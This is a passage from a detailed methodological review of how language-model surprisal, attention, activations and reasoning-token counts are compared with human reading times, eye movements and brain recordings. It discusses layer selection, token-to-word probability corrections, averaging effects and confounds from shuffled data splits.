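The version that Kuribayashi and colleagues published in December 2025 has 30 models and uses a newer Natural Stories file that fixes an alignment error. The logit-lens scores for self-paced reading fell to 9.85 in the first fifth of the layers and 2.67 in the last. Most of the drop probably comes from the new file, because the tuned-lens score for the first fifth fell from 16.88 to 8.93 with the same 14 models. The error had therefore roughly doubled the effect, but early layers still scored more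 than three times as high as late ones. The logit-lens scores for Maze also changed, to 1.18 and 23.77, probably because of the larger set of models, since the tuned-lens scores stayed the same.

### How much luck could contribute

Riccio and Maturo note that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. As in the brain-imaging study, this could favour larger models, which tend to have more layers to choose from.

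A rough calculation for Natural Stories shows the likely size of this effect. When surprisal really helps, the standard error of the total ΔLL is about √(2 × total ΔLL). The corpus has about 10,000 words, so a score of 10 in the table corresponds to a total of 100, with a standard error of about 14, or 1.4 on the table's scale. The best of 64 equally good layers would beat the best of 12 by about 1.0 on average if their errors were independent, and by about 0.3 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because words from the same story are not independent observations.

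In the corrected data, the first fifth of the layers scores about 7 higher than the last fifth. These are averages over many layers and models, so luck is a poor explanation for the early layers' advantage. Luck could matter more for the trend with size, which depends on comparing one model's best layer with another's. The significance test for that trend also overstates the evidence, because it treats the 34 correlations as independent although they share models, texts and often readers.

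Kuribayashi and colleagues also compared models without picking a best layer, by fitting a single regression to 15,833 scores from all the datasets, models and layers, with a separate term for each model. The smallest GPT-2 was the baseline for every comparison. The largest GPT-2 scored 1.3 higher, the smallest OPT model 1.5 higher and the largest OPT model 1.9 higher. In the Pythia family, the 70-million-parameter model scored 2.7 lower and the 12-billion-parameter model 1.2 higher. These figures suggest that large models do no worse than small ones when all layers are included, and that in the Pythia family they do better. However, the figures combine reading times with N400 and Maze data, and Oh and Schuler's claim was only about reading times.

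Kuribayashi and colleagues argue in their defence that good layers are easy to find. For models with at least a billion parameters, they counted what share of inner layers beat the best last-layer score in the same model family, which often came from a much smaller model. They describe the typical rate under the logit lens as around 80%. This is a good answer to the worry about luck, since an inner layer picked at random would usually have beaten that score. The answer is weaker for Pythia, where the rate averages 58% across five reading datasets, compared with about 80% for GPT-2 and OPT. On the Dundee corpus, no inner layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the family's best last-layer score.

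Under the tuned lens, the rates for three of the datasets range from 35% to 84% and average about 60%. Part of the drop comes from the mix of models, because five of the eight large models with a tuned lens are Pythias. The tuned lens should also narrow the gap, since it is trained to make each layer's predictions resemble the last layer's.

The multilingual results give the argument less support than they seem to. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested five multilingual models on gaze durations in 13 languages, and report that the best layer was not the last in 55 of 66 settings, or 85%. (Five models and 13 languages make 65 settings, which fits the percentage better.) If every layer were equally likely to be best, the best layer would come before the last 90% of the time in a ten-layer model, 96% in a 24-layer model and 98% in a 48-layer model. The last layer was therefore best more often than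 it would be by chance.

Assuming that every layer is equally likely to score best is crude, because scores change gradually from one layer to the next and so often peak at the first or last layer. Still, a rate of 85% isn't evidence that the last layer is unusually bad. The trend with model size was also weaker in this test. Using the best layer turned it from negative to positive in four languages, but it stayed negative in several others.

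### Results that depend on the lens

Kuribayashi and colleagues also propose that layers correspond to stages of human processing. Fast responses such as gaze duration would match early layers, and slower ones such as the N400 and Maze times would match late layers. In their regression on all the scores, the N400 and Maze times tended to match later layers than gaze duration did (p < 0.001 for both).

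The UCL corpus is a useful test because it has self-paced reading, gaze duration and N400 data for the same sentences. Its N400 results depend on the lens. The score is highest in the first fifth of the layers under the logit lens (57.45, against 32.26 in the last fifth), but in the last fifth under the tuned lens (37.11, against 11.31 in the first). Either lens is defensible, and a researcher who used only one would have reached a clear conclusion about which layers correspond to the N400. The published version shows the disagreement just as clearly.

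The results can also depend on which words are analyzed. Many N400 datasets cover only the last word of each sentence, so Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only words at the end of a sentence or clause. The overall pattern held, but for self-paced reading of Natural Stories, the best fifth of the layers under the tuned lens changed from the first to the last.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested other measures in the UCL corpus and report that these did not confirm the link between slow responses and late layers. Second-pass gaze duration, a slow measure that covers rereading, had a logit-lens score of 241.76 in the first fifth of the layers and 3.97 in the last. The P600, a brain response between 500 and 700 milliseconds after a word, scored 69.52 and 7.39 in the same layers. A score of 241.76 means that one word's surprisal removed about 38% of the unexplained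 variance, a share so large that early-layer surprisal may reflect something other than predictability. They conclude that the pattern seems to hold mainly for the four well-established measures, and they published the exceptions, so readers can see how far it extends.

### Layers fixed in advance or tested on new text

Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) check the advantage of inner layers most directly, in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*. They used eye-tracking data from people reading 12 short texts in English, their second language, and compared readers with large and small English vocabularies. For each of 12 models, they chose the best inner layer on 11 of the texts and tested it on the twelfth, leaving out each text in turn. The chosen layer predicted gaze duration better than the last layer in 21 of 24 cases.

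The improvement was small, less than 1% of the average error, but surprisal of any kind added little in this test. For readers with small vocabularies, adding surprisal from the chosen layer to word length and frequency reduced the error about four times as much as adding last-layer surprisal did. The advantage of inner layers therefore held on new texts.

The trend with size is less clear in these results. When the layer was chosen on other texts, the largest Qwen and Llama models beat the smallest in their families, while the largest Gemma and OLMo models did worse than the smallest, for both groups of readers. All the models have at least 4 billion parameters, and the readers were not native speakers, so the study tests Kuribayashi and colleagues' claim about size only indirectly. Still, it suggests that this claim is less secure than the one about layers.

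Hayakawa and Saggion's main measure averages the positions of all the layers, weighting each by its ΔLL, so it doesn't require choosing a best layer. For gaze duration, the average was deeper for readers with small vocabularies in 10 of 12 models, but only by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. For total time on a word, including rereading, the difference nearly disappeared. Total time had a deeper average than gaze duration in most comparisons, which agrees with the proposed link between slow responses and late layers.

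Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, chose their layers in advance, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's depth, and used whole activation vectors instead of surprisal. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a regression more predictors, so a larger model could fit better for that reason alone. To control for this, they compared trained Pythia models with untrained copies of the same size. Larger untrained models also tended to predict human data better. The trained models' advantage over the untrained copies shrank with size at every depth, and on most datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters.

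This result doesn't directly contradict Kuribayashi and colleagues, because surprisal is a single number per word whatever the model's size. The result may also depend on how Lin and colleagues divided the data. They followed earlier work on the same datasets, and Oh and Schuler had divided theirs by combinations of reader and sentence. With that method, the same sentence can appear in both the fitting and the test data, read by different people. The regression could then use a vector of up to 5,120 numbers to learn how long people spend on each word, even if the model was untrained. This would narrow the gap between trained and untrained models as the vectors grew. Holding out whole texts would show whether this happened.

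*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) took a third approach, using both vectors and surprisal to predict eye-tracking data in five languages, mainly with the multilingual model mGPT. In English, vectors from early layers predicted first fixations and gaze duration better than surprisal did. But in 16 of 18 comparisons, logit-lens surprisal predicted best when it came from one of the last two of the model's 24 layers. This is nearly the reverse of Kuribayashi and colleagues' result for gaze duration.

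Tsipidi and colleagues relate this to mGPT's modest size of 1.3 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, because at least 80% of the internal layers of the equally large OPT 1.3B beat the earlier record on each of Kuribayashi and colleagues' five reading datasets. Differences in training data, languages or reading corpora may matter more. Tsipidi and colleagues tested their regressions on held-out text but picked the best layer from the same test results. This favours the vectors in their comparison of the best of 24 layers with ordinary last-layer surprisal.

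Riccio and Maturo handled selection more strictly. They asked whether the depth at which a model settles on its prediction for a word matters. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position of the changes in a word's surprisal from layer to layer, weighted by the size of each change. As a control, they included surprisal from the best single layer, which they chose using only the training data. They tested everything on held-out text.

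Words that the models resolved later took people slightly longer to read. Resolution depth improved the score by 0.26 (p = 0.001), about 2% of what last-layer surprisal had added. With the eight corpora treated as a sample of possible corpora, the average improvement was 0.07 and not significant. The lens made a difference here too. With the logit lens and without the model's input layer, the improvement was 0.01. Riccio and Maturo also report that a revised paper on the tuned lens describes the publicly released lenses as severely undertrained. Kuribayashi and colleagues used those lenses, so better-trained ones might change their tuned-lens results.

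Another option is to test every layer and correct for the number of tests. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) did this in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* with Mamba, a model whose layers each calculate how much to update their memory at every word. On Natural Stories, the size of this update predicted reading times in 20 of 24 layers. The effect remained significant in eight layers after controlling for GPT-2 surprisal and simple properties of the words.

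The advantage of early layers may also be limited to ordinary text. Hayakawa and Saggion report that *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) found that early layers fit naturalistic reading better, while later layers better capture the difficulty of challenging sentence structures. Riccio and Maturo add that the change in a word's probability between the first and last layers helped to explain reading times for garden-path sentences, which at first lead readers into a wrong analysis. This measure always uses the same two layers, so researchers do not have to search for the best one.

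### Why early layers might fit better

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers use less context, which makes them resemble human readers, whose working memory is limited. As evidence, they show that surprisal from early layers is closer to bigram surprisal, which depends only on the previous word, while surprisal from later layers is closer to that of a large model using the full context.

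A simpler reading of the same evidence is that early layers supply a rough measure of how often two words occur together. Kuribayashi and colleagues controlled for the length and frequency of single words but not for bigram surprisal, so their regression can't rule this out. Riccio and Maturo controlled for bigram surprisal, but they tested resolution depth, not the advantage of early layers.

An experiment that built memory limits into models gives the working-memory explanation little support. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained small models whose access to earlier words faded with distance. When the most recent few words stayed fully available, these models predicted text better than ordinary models of the same size and did better on grammar tests, but their surprisal predicted human reading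 times worse. If using less context were enough to make surprisal more human-like, the fit to reading times should have improved. However, the models had only about 14 million parameters, and fading attention during training may differ from the limits on the early layers of a large model.

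## Averaging over tokens, attention heads and readers

Reading researchers usually assign each word one surprisal value and often one reading time averaged over many people. They compute both numbers by combining smaller measurements, and how they combine them can change the result even when the model stays the same.

### From tokens to words

Models assign probabilities to tokens, but reading times belong to words. When a word consists of two tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

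P(t₁ t₂ | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum, so researchers add up the surprisals of a word's tokens. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of eye movements in Chinese, uses this method.

In English, the sum usually leaves out the probability that the word ends after its last token. Most current tokenizers attach the space to the front of the next word, so no token marks where a word ends. Suppose a tokenizer splits "carpet" into " car" and "pet". After "The", a model gives " car" a probability of 0.10. After "The car", it gives "pet" 0.60 and leaves 0.40 for tokens that begin a new word, including 0.10 for " was". After "The carpet", a new word is certain to follow.

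The usual method gives "car" a probability of 0.10 and "carpet" 0.06. These add up to 0.16, but the model assigned only 0.10 to everything that starts with " car". The method fails to multiply the probability of "car" by 0.40, the chance that the word ends there.

| Word | Usual method | With the word's end counted |
|---|---|---|
| "car" after "The" | 0.10 (3.3 bits) | 0.04 (4.6 bits) |
| "carpet" after "The" | 0.06 (4.1 bits) | 0.06 (4.1 bits) |
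| "was" after "The car" | 0.10 (3.3 bits) | 0.25 (2.0 bits) |

The correction moves 1.3 bits from "was" to "car" and leaves the total for "car was" at 6.6 bits. As a result, "car" goes from being more predictable than "carpet" to being less predictable.

Two teams worked out this correction at about the same time: Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, and Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. In general form it is

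P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × P(new word next | context, word) / P(new word next | context)

The division removes the probability that the previous word has ended, which the usual method counts as part of the current word's probability. Oh and Schuler add that readers can see where a word ends. Someone who presses a key and sees "mat" knows that the word is complete, while the model still assigns some probability to "matron".

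The correction mattered most where a model assigned a high probability to punctuation. In a garden-path sentence containing "left the room turned", readers first take "the room" as the object of "left", then discover that it is the subject of "turned". GPT-2 assigns a high probability to a comma after "room". The usual method adds the surprisal from the missing comma to "turned", while the correction adds it to "room". Oh and Schuler found that corrected surprisal predicted a smaller slowdown on the two words after "turned", and the change was significant in all but one comparison. Surprisal already predicted much less slowing than people show in such sentences, so the correction widened the gap.

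For ordinary text, the two teams got opposite results on the same two corpora, Natural Stories and Dundee. Oh and Schuler found that corrected surprisal from Pythia models fitted reading times worse than uncorrected surprisal, especially early in the models' training. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved the fit on these corpora and two others. The gains were largest on the Provo corpus, where the score for GPT-2 Large rose from 2.89 to 3.10. On Dundee, the scores were close to 1 and rose by 0.01. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differed because the two teams used different control variables.

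Large models still scored worse than small ones at the last layer after either team's correction. Pimentel and Meister's scores on Natural Stories fell from 4.79 for the smallest Pythia model to 2.45 for the largest with the usual method, and from 4.86 to 2.47 with the corrected one. The error therefore has very little effect on the trend with model size, though it matters a good deal for claims about particular words.

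Counting the word's end is harder to justify in Chinese, where no spaces show readers the boundaries between words. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) defines surprisal for any stretch of characters, however the tokenizer splits the text. Researchers then have to choose the stretch, including whether it contains the space before a word or the one after it.

Brain studies involve a similar choice when researchers pool activations, and some ways of extracting them favour one class of model over another.

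### Attention weights and eye movements

Other researchers compare where readers look with a model's attention weights. In an attention step, the model updates each token's activations with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which calculates its own weights. Eye movements are a natural comparison because people look longer or more often at material that is harder to process. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) takes this assumption from Just and Carpenter's 1980 model of reading.

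A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer produces 144 tables of attention weights for each sentence, while the eye tracker gives one looking time per word. The simplest way to reduce these tables to one number per word, called raw attention, is to pick a layer, average its heads and add up the attention each word receives.

Averaging over attention heads can hide a match with human data or create one that no single head shows. Suppose one of 12 heads correlates with looking times at 0.6, the other 11 don't correlate with them, and the heads are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. The average of the 12 correlates with looking times at only 0.17. If every head instead correlates with looking times at 0.2 and the heads are otherwise unrelated to each other, the average correlates at 0.58.

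Raw attention in a high layer is also hard to interpret, because the activations at each position already contain information from other words. Attention rollout and attention flow trace the weights back to the input. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path from a high layer down to a word and adds up the products. Flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could pass through the pipes from the word to the high layer.

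The methods can disagree even in a tiny example. Suppose a two-layer model reads "dogs bark", and a summary token in the upper layer gives 0.7 of its attention to the position of "dogs" and 0.3 to the position of "bark". In the lower layer, the "dogs" position drew 0.45 from "dogs" and 0.55 from "bark", and the "bark" position drew 0.7 from "dogs" and 0.3 from "bark". (Both methods normally also count the information that passes through a layer unchanged, which this example ignores.)

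| Method | "dogs" | "bark" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, upper layer | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Rollout | 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.525 | 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.475 |
| Flow | 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75 | 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85 |

If people looked longer at "bark", only flow would match them.

*Every word counts* (2022) compared first-layer attention in a multilingual model with the share of time that native speakers spent looking at each word. The correlation varied greatly between languages. It was higher for careful reading than for fast, shallow reading, and lower for people with higher test scores. The study links the high correlations in Finnish and Turkish to readers skipping few words in those languages. It also cites Eberle and colleagues (2022) for the finding that attention correlates better with looking times when it is spread broadly over the sentence, as it tends to be in early layers.

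Word length may explain that last finding. Attention spread evenly over tokens carries no information about which words matter, but if researchers add it up within each word, a three-token word gets three times as much as a one-token word. Long words tend to have more tokens, and people look at them for longer, so these totals would correlate with looking times. If researchers averaged within each word instead, every word would get the same value and there would be no correlation. A comparison of attention with gaze therefore needs to control for word length and number of tokens.

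Most of the 2025 and 2026 reading studies in the previous section use surprisal or activations instead of attention. Researchers then don't have to choose between raw attention, rollout and flow, but they still have to choose a layer.

### More readers, higher correlations

One person's reading time for one word is mostly noise. In one Chinese corpus that *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* uses, the average total time on a word is 282 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 196. Averaging over readers removes much of this noise and raises the correlation with any model that has a real relationship to reading times.

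The size of the increase depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that would reappear with new readers. If a single reader's times have reliability r, the average of n readers has reliability

Rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

and the expected correlation with the model is the true correlation multiplied by √Rₙ, which is the noise ceiling from the first section. The true correlation here is the one that researchers would find with an unlimited number of readers. With a true correlation of 0.5 and a single-reader reliability of 0.1, the results are:

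| Readers averaged | Reliability | Expected correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 23% |

The model is the same in every row, but a team that averaged over 100 readers would report a correlation three times as high as one that analysed readers individually, and about a third higher than one that averaged over ten, the number in the Dundee corpus.

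Averaging doesn't create a correlation where the true one is zero. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) defends averaging because response times are noisy and vary between people, so combining many of them helps isolate the effect of difficulty. This is reasonable if the claim is about people on average. Dividing each correlation by its noise ceiling makes the rows comparable, because 0.16/√0.10 and 0.48/√0.92 are both about 0.5. Without that step, a difference between two published correlations may only reflect how many people took part.

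Delta log-likelihood has the same problem. If surprisal were the only predictor, the increase from 0.16 to 0.48 would raise the score per data point from about 13 to 130 on Kuribayashi and colleagues' scale. Pimentel and Meister averaged reading times over participants, while Oh and Schuler's regressions included predictors that vary between readers, such as whether the reader had looked at the previous word. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable in size.

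Averaging over readers can also hide differences between them. *Every word counts* reports lower correlations for people with high test scores, a difference that a pooled analysis would not have shown.

### Across tasks, across problems and within a problem

Averaging over problems can change what a correlation means as well as its size. A public exchange about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, shows why.

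*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), which Vankov and colleagues criticised, compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' reasoning on seven kinds of task. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the most demanding were puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another.

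The study reports correlations within and across tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlations for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.57 on average across problems within a task and 0.97 across tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* reports correlations between 0.34 and 0.89 for individual tasks, using response times averaged over people.

The correlation of 0.97 across task averages is much less informative than it looks. A model could write roughly 200 tokens for every arithmetic problem and 8,000 for every grid puzzle, with random variation unrelated to how hard each problem is. People also spend far longer on grid puzzles. If the other tasks fell in between, the correlation across task averages could be almost perfect even if the correlation within every task was zero. The correlation across tasks also uses only seven points. If the tasks were a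 random sample of possible tasks, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1.

Correlations across problems within a task are better evidence that the model responds to difficulty, but they can still reflect something simpler, such as problem length. Longer problems take longer to read, and a model may also write more about them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), problem length alone correlated with people's response times at 0.669. After the researchers removed the effect of length from both measures, the correlation for gpt-oss-120b remained highly significant.

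Vankov and colleagues objected to the causal interpretation of these correlations, not to the level at which de Varda and colleagues computed them. Besides the experiment described earlier, in which changing the length of one model's reasoning barely affected its accuracy, they propose that the correlations arise because developers train models on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions. Such training could produce a correlation both within and across tasks, so neither figure can rule out this explanation. In their reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and reflect important dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang summarise the replies as defending a match in what problems demand of people and models, without claiming that both follow the same steps.

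Hu and Wang then ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on six of the tasks, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting. But the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, and made only a modest difference on the other tasks. If it had as little effect in Vankov and colleagues' experiment, then stable accuracy across the three settings is weak evidence against a causal role for the reasoning. The argument would then depend mostly on the condition in which they removed the reasoning altogether.

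The two teams also reached different conclusions about arithmetic. Vankov and colleagues found that the number of digits made little difference, but they used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang used 168 problems and compared harder and easier ones in four respects: the number of digits, the number of values to combine, whether the sum involved carrying, and whether it was addition or subtraction. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

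Those 48 comparisons are really 16, each repeated at three settings that barely changed the output. Even so, 15 or 16 out of 16 is a consistent pattern. It is also compatible with the result for digits, because the direction of an effect does not determine its size. The number of values had a strong effect throughout, whereas the only comparison of digits that Hu and Wang detail for gpt-oss-120b was barely significant (p = 0.045). A correlation across all the arithmetic problems could therefore be high even if the model responded only weakly to the number of digits.

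Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared different attempts at the same problem in data released by de Varda and colleagues. Across the 400 grid puzzles, correlations between the reasoning models' token counts and people's response times ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. For a given puzzle, however, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, since people who failed had often given up early. The models' successful attempts were about 21% shorter than their failed ones, since models that failed had usually kept writing.

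The time people spend on puzzles also shows how pooling can hide an effect. Harder puzzles take longer and people fail them more often, so longer times are associated with failure across puzzles, but with success among attempts at the same puzzle. When Wang pooled all the attempts, the two associations nearly cancelled out and time appeared to have little to do with success.

The contrast between people and models persisted under several specifications for the grid puzzles, but it is less certain for a relational reasoning task in the same data. Wang found that the models' successful attempts at this task were about 36% longer than their failed ones when he analysed the models alone, but about 39% shorter when he fitted people and models together on the 58 problems they shared. The gap between people and models was 0.97 log units in the joint analysis and 0.11 when he analysed the groups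 separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few problems could have strongly influenced the results.

Even within a single problem, the analysis compares different models with each other and, for the most part, different people with each other, because the data contain one attempt per model at each problem and don't identify people. It therefore can't show how one model's chance of success changes as it writes more. Wang proposes testing this by randomly assigning token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem.

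## Brain scores: data splits, simple confounds and control rules

In 2021, researchers reported that GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity during reading about as well as the noise in the recordings allows. A later team re-analysed the same recordings and found that much of this success depended on how the first team had split the data for testing. Simple features, such as sentence length and the individual words in a sentence, could account for most of the rest.

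### The 2021 study

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings, named after the researchers who collected them. It reported the brain score of each model's best layer as a share of the noise ceiling.

| Dataset | Recording | Participants | Material | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
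| Pereira | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences from short passages, read one sentence at a time | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read one word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Blank | fMRI | 5 | Eight spoken stories of about five minutes each | 0.20 | 32% |

On the Pereira data, a score near 100% means a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and real responses. The model therefore explains about 10% of the variation in a typical voxel, although the score could be read as nearly all of it. The score of 32% on the Blank data means a correlation of about 0.06.

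Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44, averaged over the datasets). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, had no such relationship with brain scores. Models that scored high on one dataset also tended to score high on the others. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised for prediction.

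An untrained GPT-2 XL, with random weights, still had an average score of about 51% across the three datasets. Random vectors of the same length, one for each word, averaged less than 15%, so having many numbers to fit was not enough to explain the untrained model's score. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the architecture of these networks might be somewhat brain-like, and that human cortex might also start with a structure that makes language easy to learn.

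### How a shuffled split rewards closeness in time

Schrimpf and colleagues fitted each regression on 80% of the stimuli and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times with a different 20%. According to Hadidi and colleagues, they used shuffled splits. On the Pereira data, such a split works as follows:

1. A participant reads a passage of four sentences, eight seconds apart. The participant's alertness may change little in that time, so the four brain responses can resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the words.
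2. The random draw puts the third sentence in the test data and leaves the other three in the training data.
3. The regression learns which brain response goes with the features of those three sentences.
4. If the third sentence has similar features, the regression predicts a similar response, which is roughly right.

The features only have to be similar within a passage and different between passages. They don't have to carry any information about language.

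A small calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that a share s of the variance in a voxel is common to all four sentences of a passage and the rest is independent noise. If the prediction for the third sentence is the average response to the other three, its correlation with the real response is

r = s / √(s + (1 − s)/3)

A share of 10% gives a correlation of 0.16, and 20% gives 0.29. A share of 22% would reach 0.32, the noise ceiling that Schrimpf and colleagues estimated for this dataset.

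Feghhi and colleagues tested the idea by building features that encode closeness in time and nothing else. They called the result the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM). For two passages, A and B, with three sentences each, the features would look something like this:

| Sentence | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
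| A2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

If A2 is in the test data and A1 and A3 are in the training data, the regression learns from A1 and A3 what to predict when the first three features are above zero. A contiguous split would put all of passage A in the test data. The first three features would then be zero throughout training, so the regression could not learn weights for them and would predict the same average response for A1, A2 and A3. OASM therefore scores zero under contiguous splits by design.

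A shuffled split can raise GPT-2 XL's brain score in the same way. The model's activations also tend to be similar within a passage, because the sentences share a topic and the model processes each one with the earlier ones as context.

### Shuffled and contiguous splits compared

Feghhi and colleagues published the first re-analysis in 2024. The same five researchers, with Hadidi as first author, published a larger one in *Nature Communications* in April 2026. One of them, Idan Blank, was also an author of the 2021 study. The larger analysis covers 45 models, 36 of them from the original set. It pools each model's activations by taking the last token, the average or the sum, and compares ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so works better with thousands of features.

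With shuffled splits, OASM roughly matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. In the 2024 analysis, it beat GPT-2 XL in both experiments in the Pereira data and did about 92% as well on the Fedorenko data. On the Blank data, it explained 104 times as much variance, mainly because GPT-2 XL explained almost none.

Hadidi and colleagues also report that GPT-2 XL never predicted brain responses significantly better than OASM under shuffled splits. This result is less informative for the Fedorenko and Blank data than for the Pereira data, because with five participants the lowest p-value their test can normally produce is 1/32, or 0.031. GPT-2 XL would have had to predict better than OASM in every participant to reach significance.

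Beating GPT-2 XL doesn't show that OASM predicts the same part of the brain response. To measure the overlap, Hadidi and colleagues combined both sets of features in one regression and calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) / R² of GPT-2 XL

where R² is the share of variance explained in test data. If GPT-2 XL explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 2.5% and the two together explain 3.1%, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.6 points. The simple features account for 80% of what it explains. The table gives the results for OASM, along with the correlation between GPT-2 XL's layer-by-layer scores under the two kinds of split.

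| | Pereira | Fedorenko | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that OASM accounts for (shuffled) | Over 80% | Over 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Recording sites where GPT-2 XL adds significantly to OASM (shuffled) | About 20% | About 30% | None |
| Correlation between layer scores, last token | −0.60 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Correlation between layer scores, average | −0.86 | 0.57 | −0.65 |
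| Correlation between layer scores, sum | −0.85 | 0.52 | −0.44 |

The negative correlations mean that shuffled splits changed the ranking of layers as well as raising scores. On the Pereira data, early and late layers of GPT-2 XL did best with shuffled splits, while middle layers did best with contiguous ones. A researcher asking which layers most resemble the brain would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on the split.

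One advantage of shuffled splits is that the training data cover more topics. Hadidi and colleagues kept most of this advantage on the Pereira data by putting at most one passage per topic in each test set. Each of the two Pereira experiments has its own 24 topics, with four passages per topic in the larger experiment and three in the smaller one, so the training data always included other passages on the same topic.

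### Sentence length, position and single words

GPT-2 XL's scores fell under contiguous splits, but it still predicted brain responses significantly better than OASM, which scored zero. Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining success simple features could explain. They started with the number of words in each sentence and the sentence's position in the passage. Next they added a vector for each word that is the same in every context, and finally features for word senses and syntax. The table shows the percentage of variance that each combination explained in the two Pereira experiments.

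| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Sentence position and length | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| With word vectors | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| With word senses and syntax | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| With GPT-2 XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Position, length and word vectors together predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did in the smaller experiment, but GPT-2 XL still led by 0.67 percentage points in the larger one. Position and length alone predicted it far better in one experiment than in the other, although both used similar passages.

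Hadidi and colleagues repeated the analysis on all three datasets. Their simple features were position and word rate (the number of words in a sentence or in two seconds of speech). For the Pereira data, they added word vectors from GloVe, an older method based on how often words occur together.

| | Pereira | Fedorenko | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Position, word rate, GloVe | Position | Position, word rate |
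| Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance they account for | Over 85% | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Recording sites where GPT-2 XL adds significantly | About 3.4% | About 4.7% | None |

The figure for the Blank data is not very informative, because GPT-2 XL hardly predicted these recordings. Feghhi and colleagues found no region where it did significantly better than a constant prediction, after correcting for the number of tests. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that the percentage becomes unstable when the variance to be accounted for is close to zero.

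The other two percentages show overlap between GPT-2 XL and the simple features, but they don't show that GPT-2 XL succeeds only because it encodes those features. In the earlier example with 3.0%, 2.5% and 3.1%, applying the same formula in reverse shows that GPT-2 XL accounts for 96% of what the simple features explain. Researchers reasonably prefer the simple features as the explanation because they are simpler, but the percentages don't establish that this explanation is correct.

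The features are also not all confounds in the same sense. Word rate has little theoretical interest. GloVe vectors carry information about word meaning, which is central to understanding language. If GPT-2 XL predicts brain activity mostly through word meanings, that undermines claims about sentence structure and context, but the model and the brain still share something linguistic. Position is ambiguous. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word to the last, and the researchers who collected the data had linked this rise to the gradual construction of meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say that they can't tell whether such responses reflect position itself or language content that changes with position.

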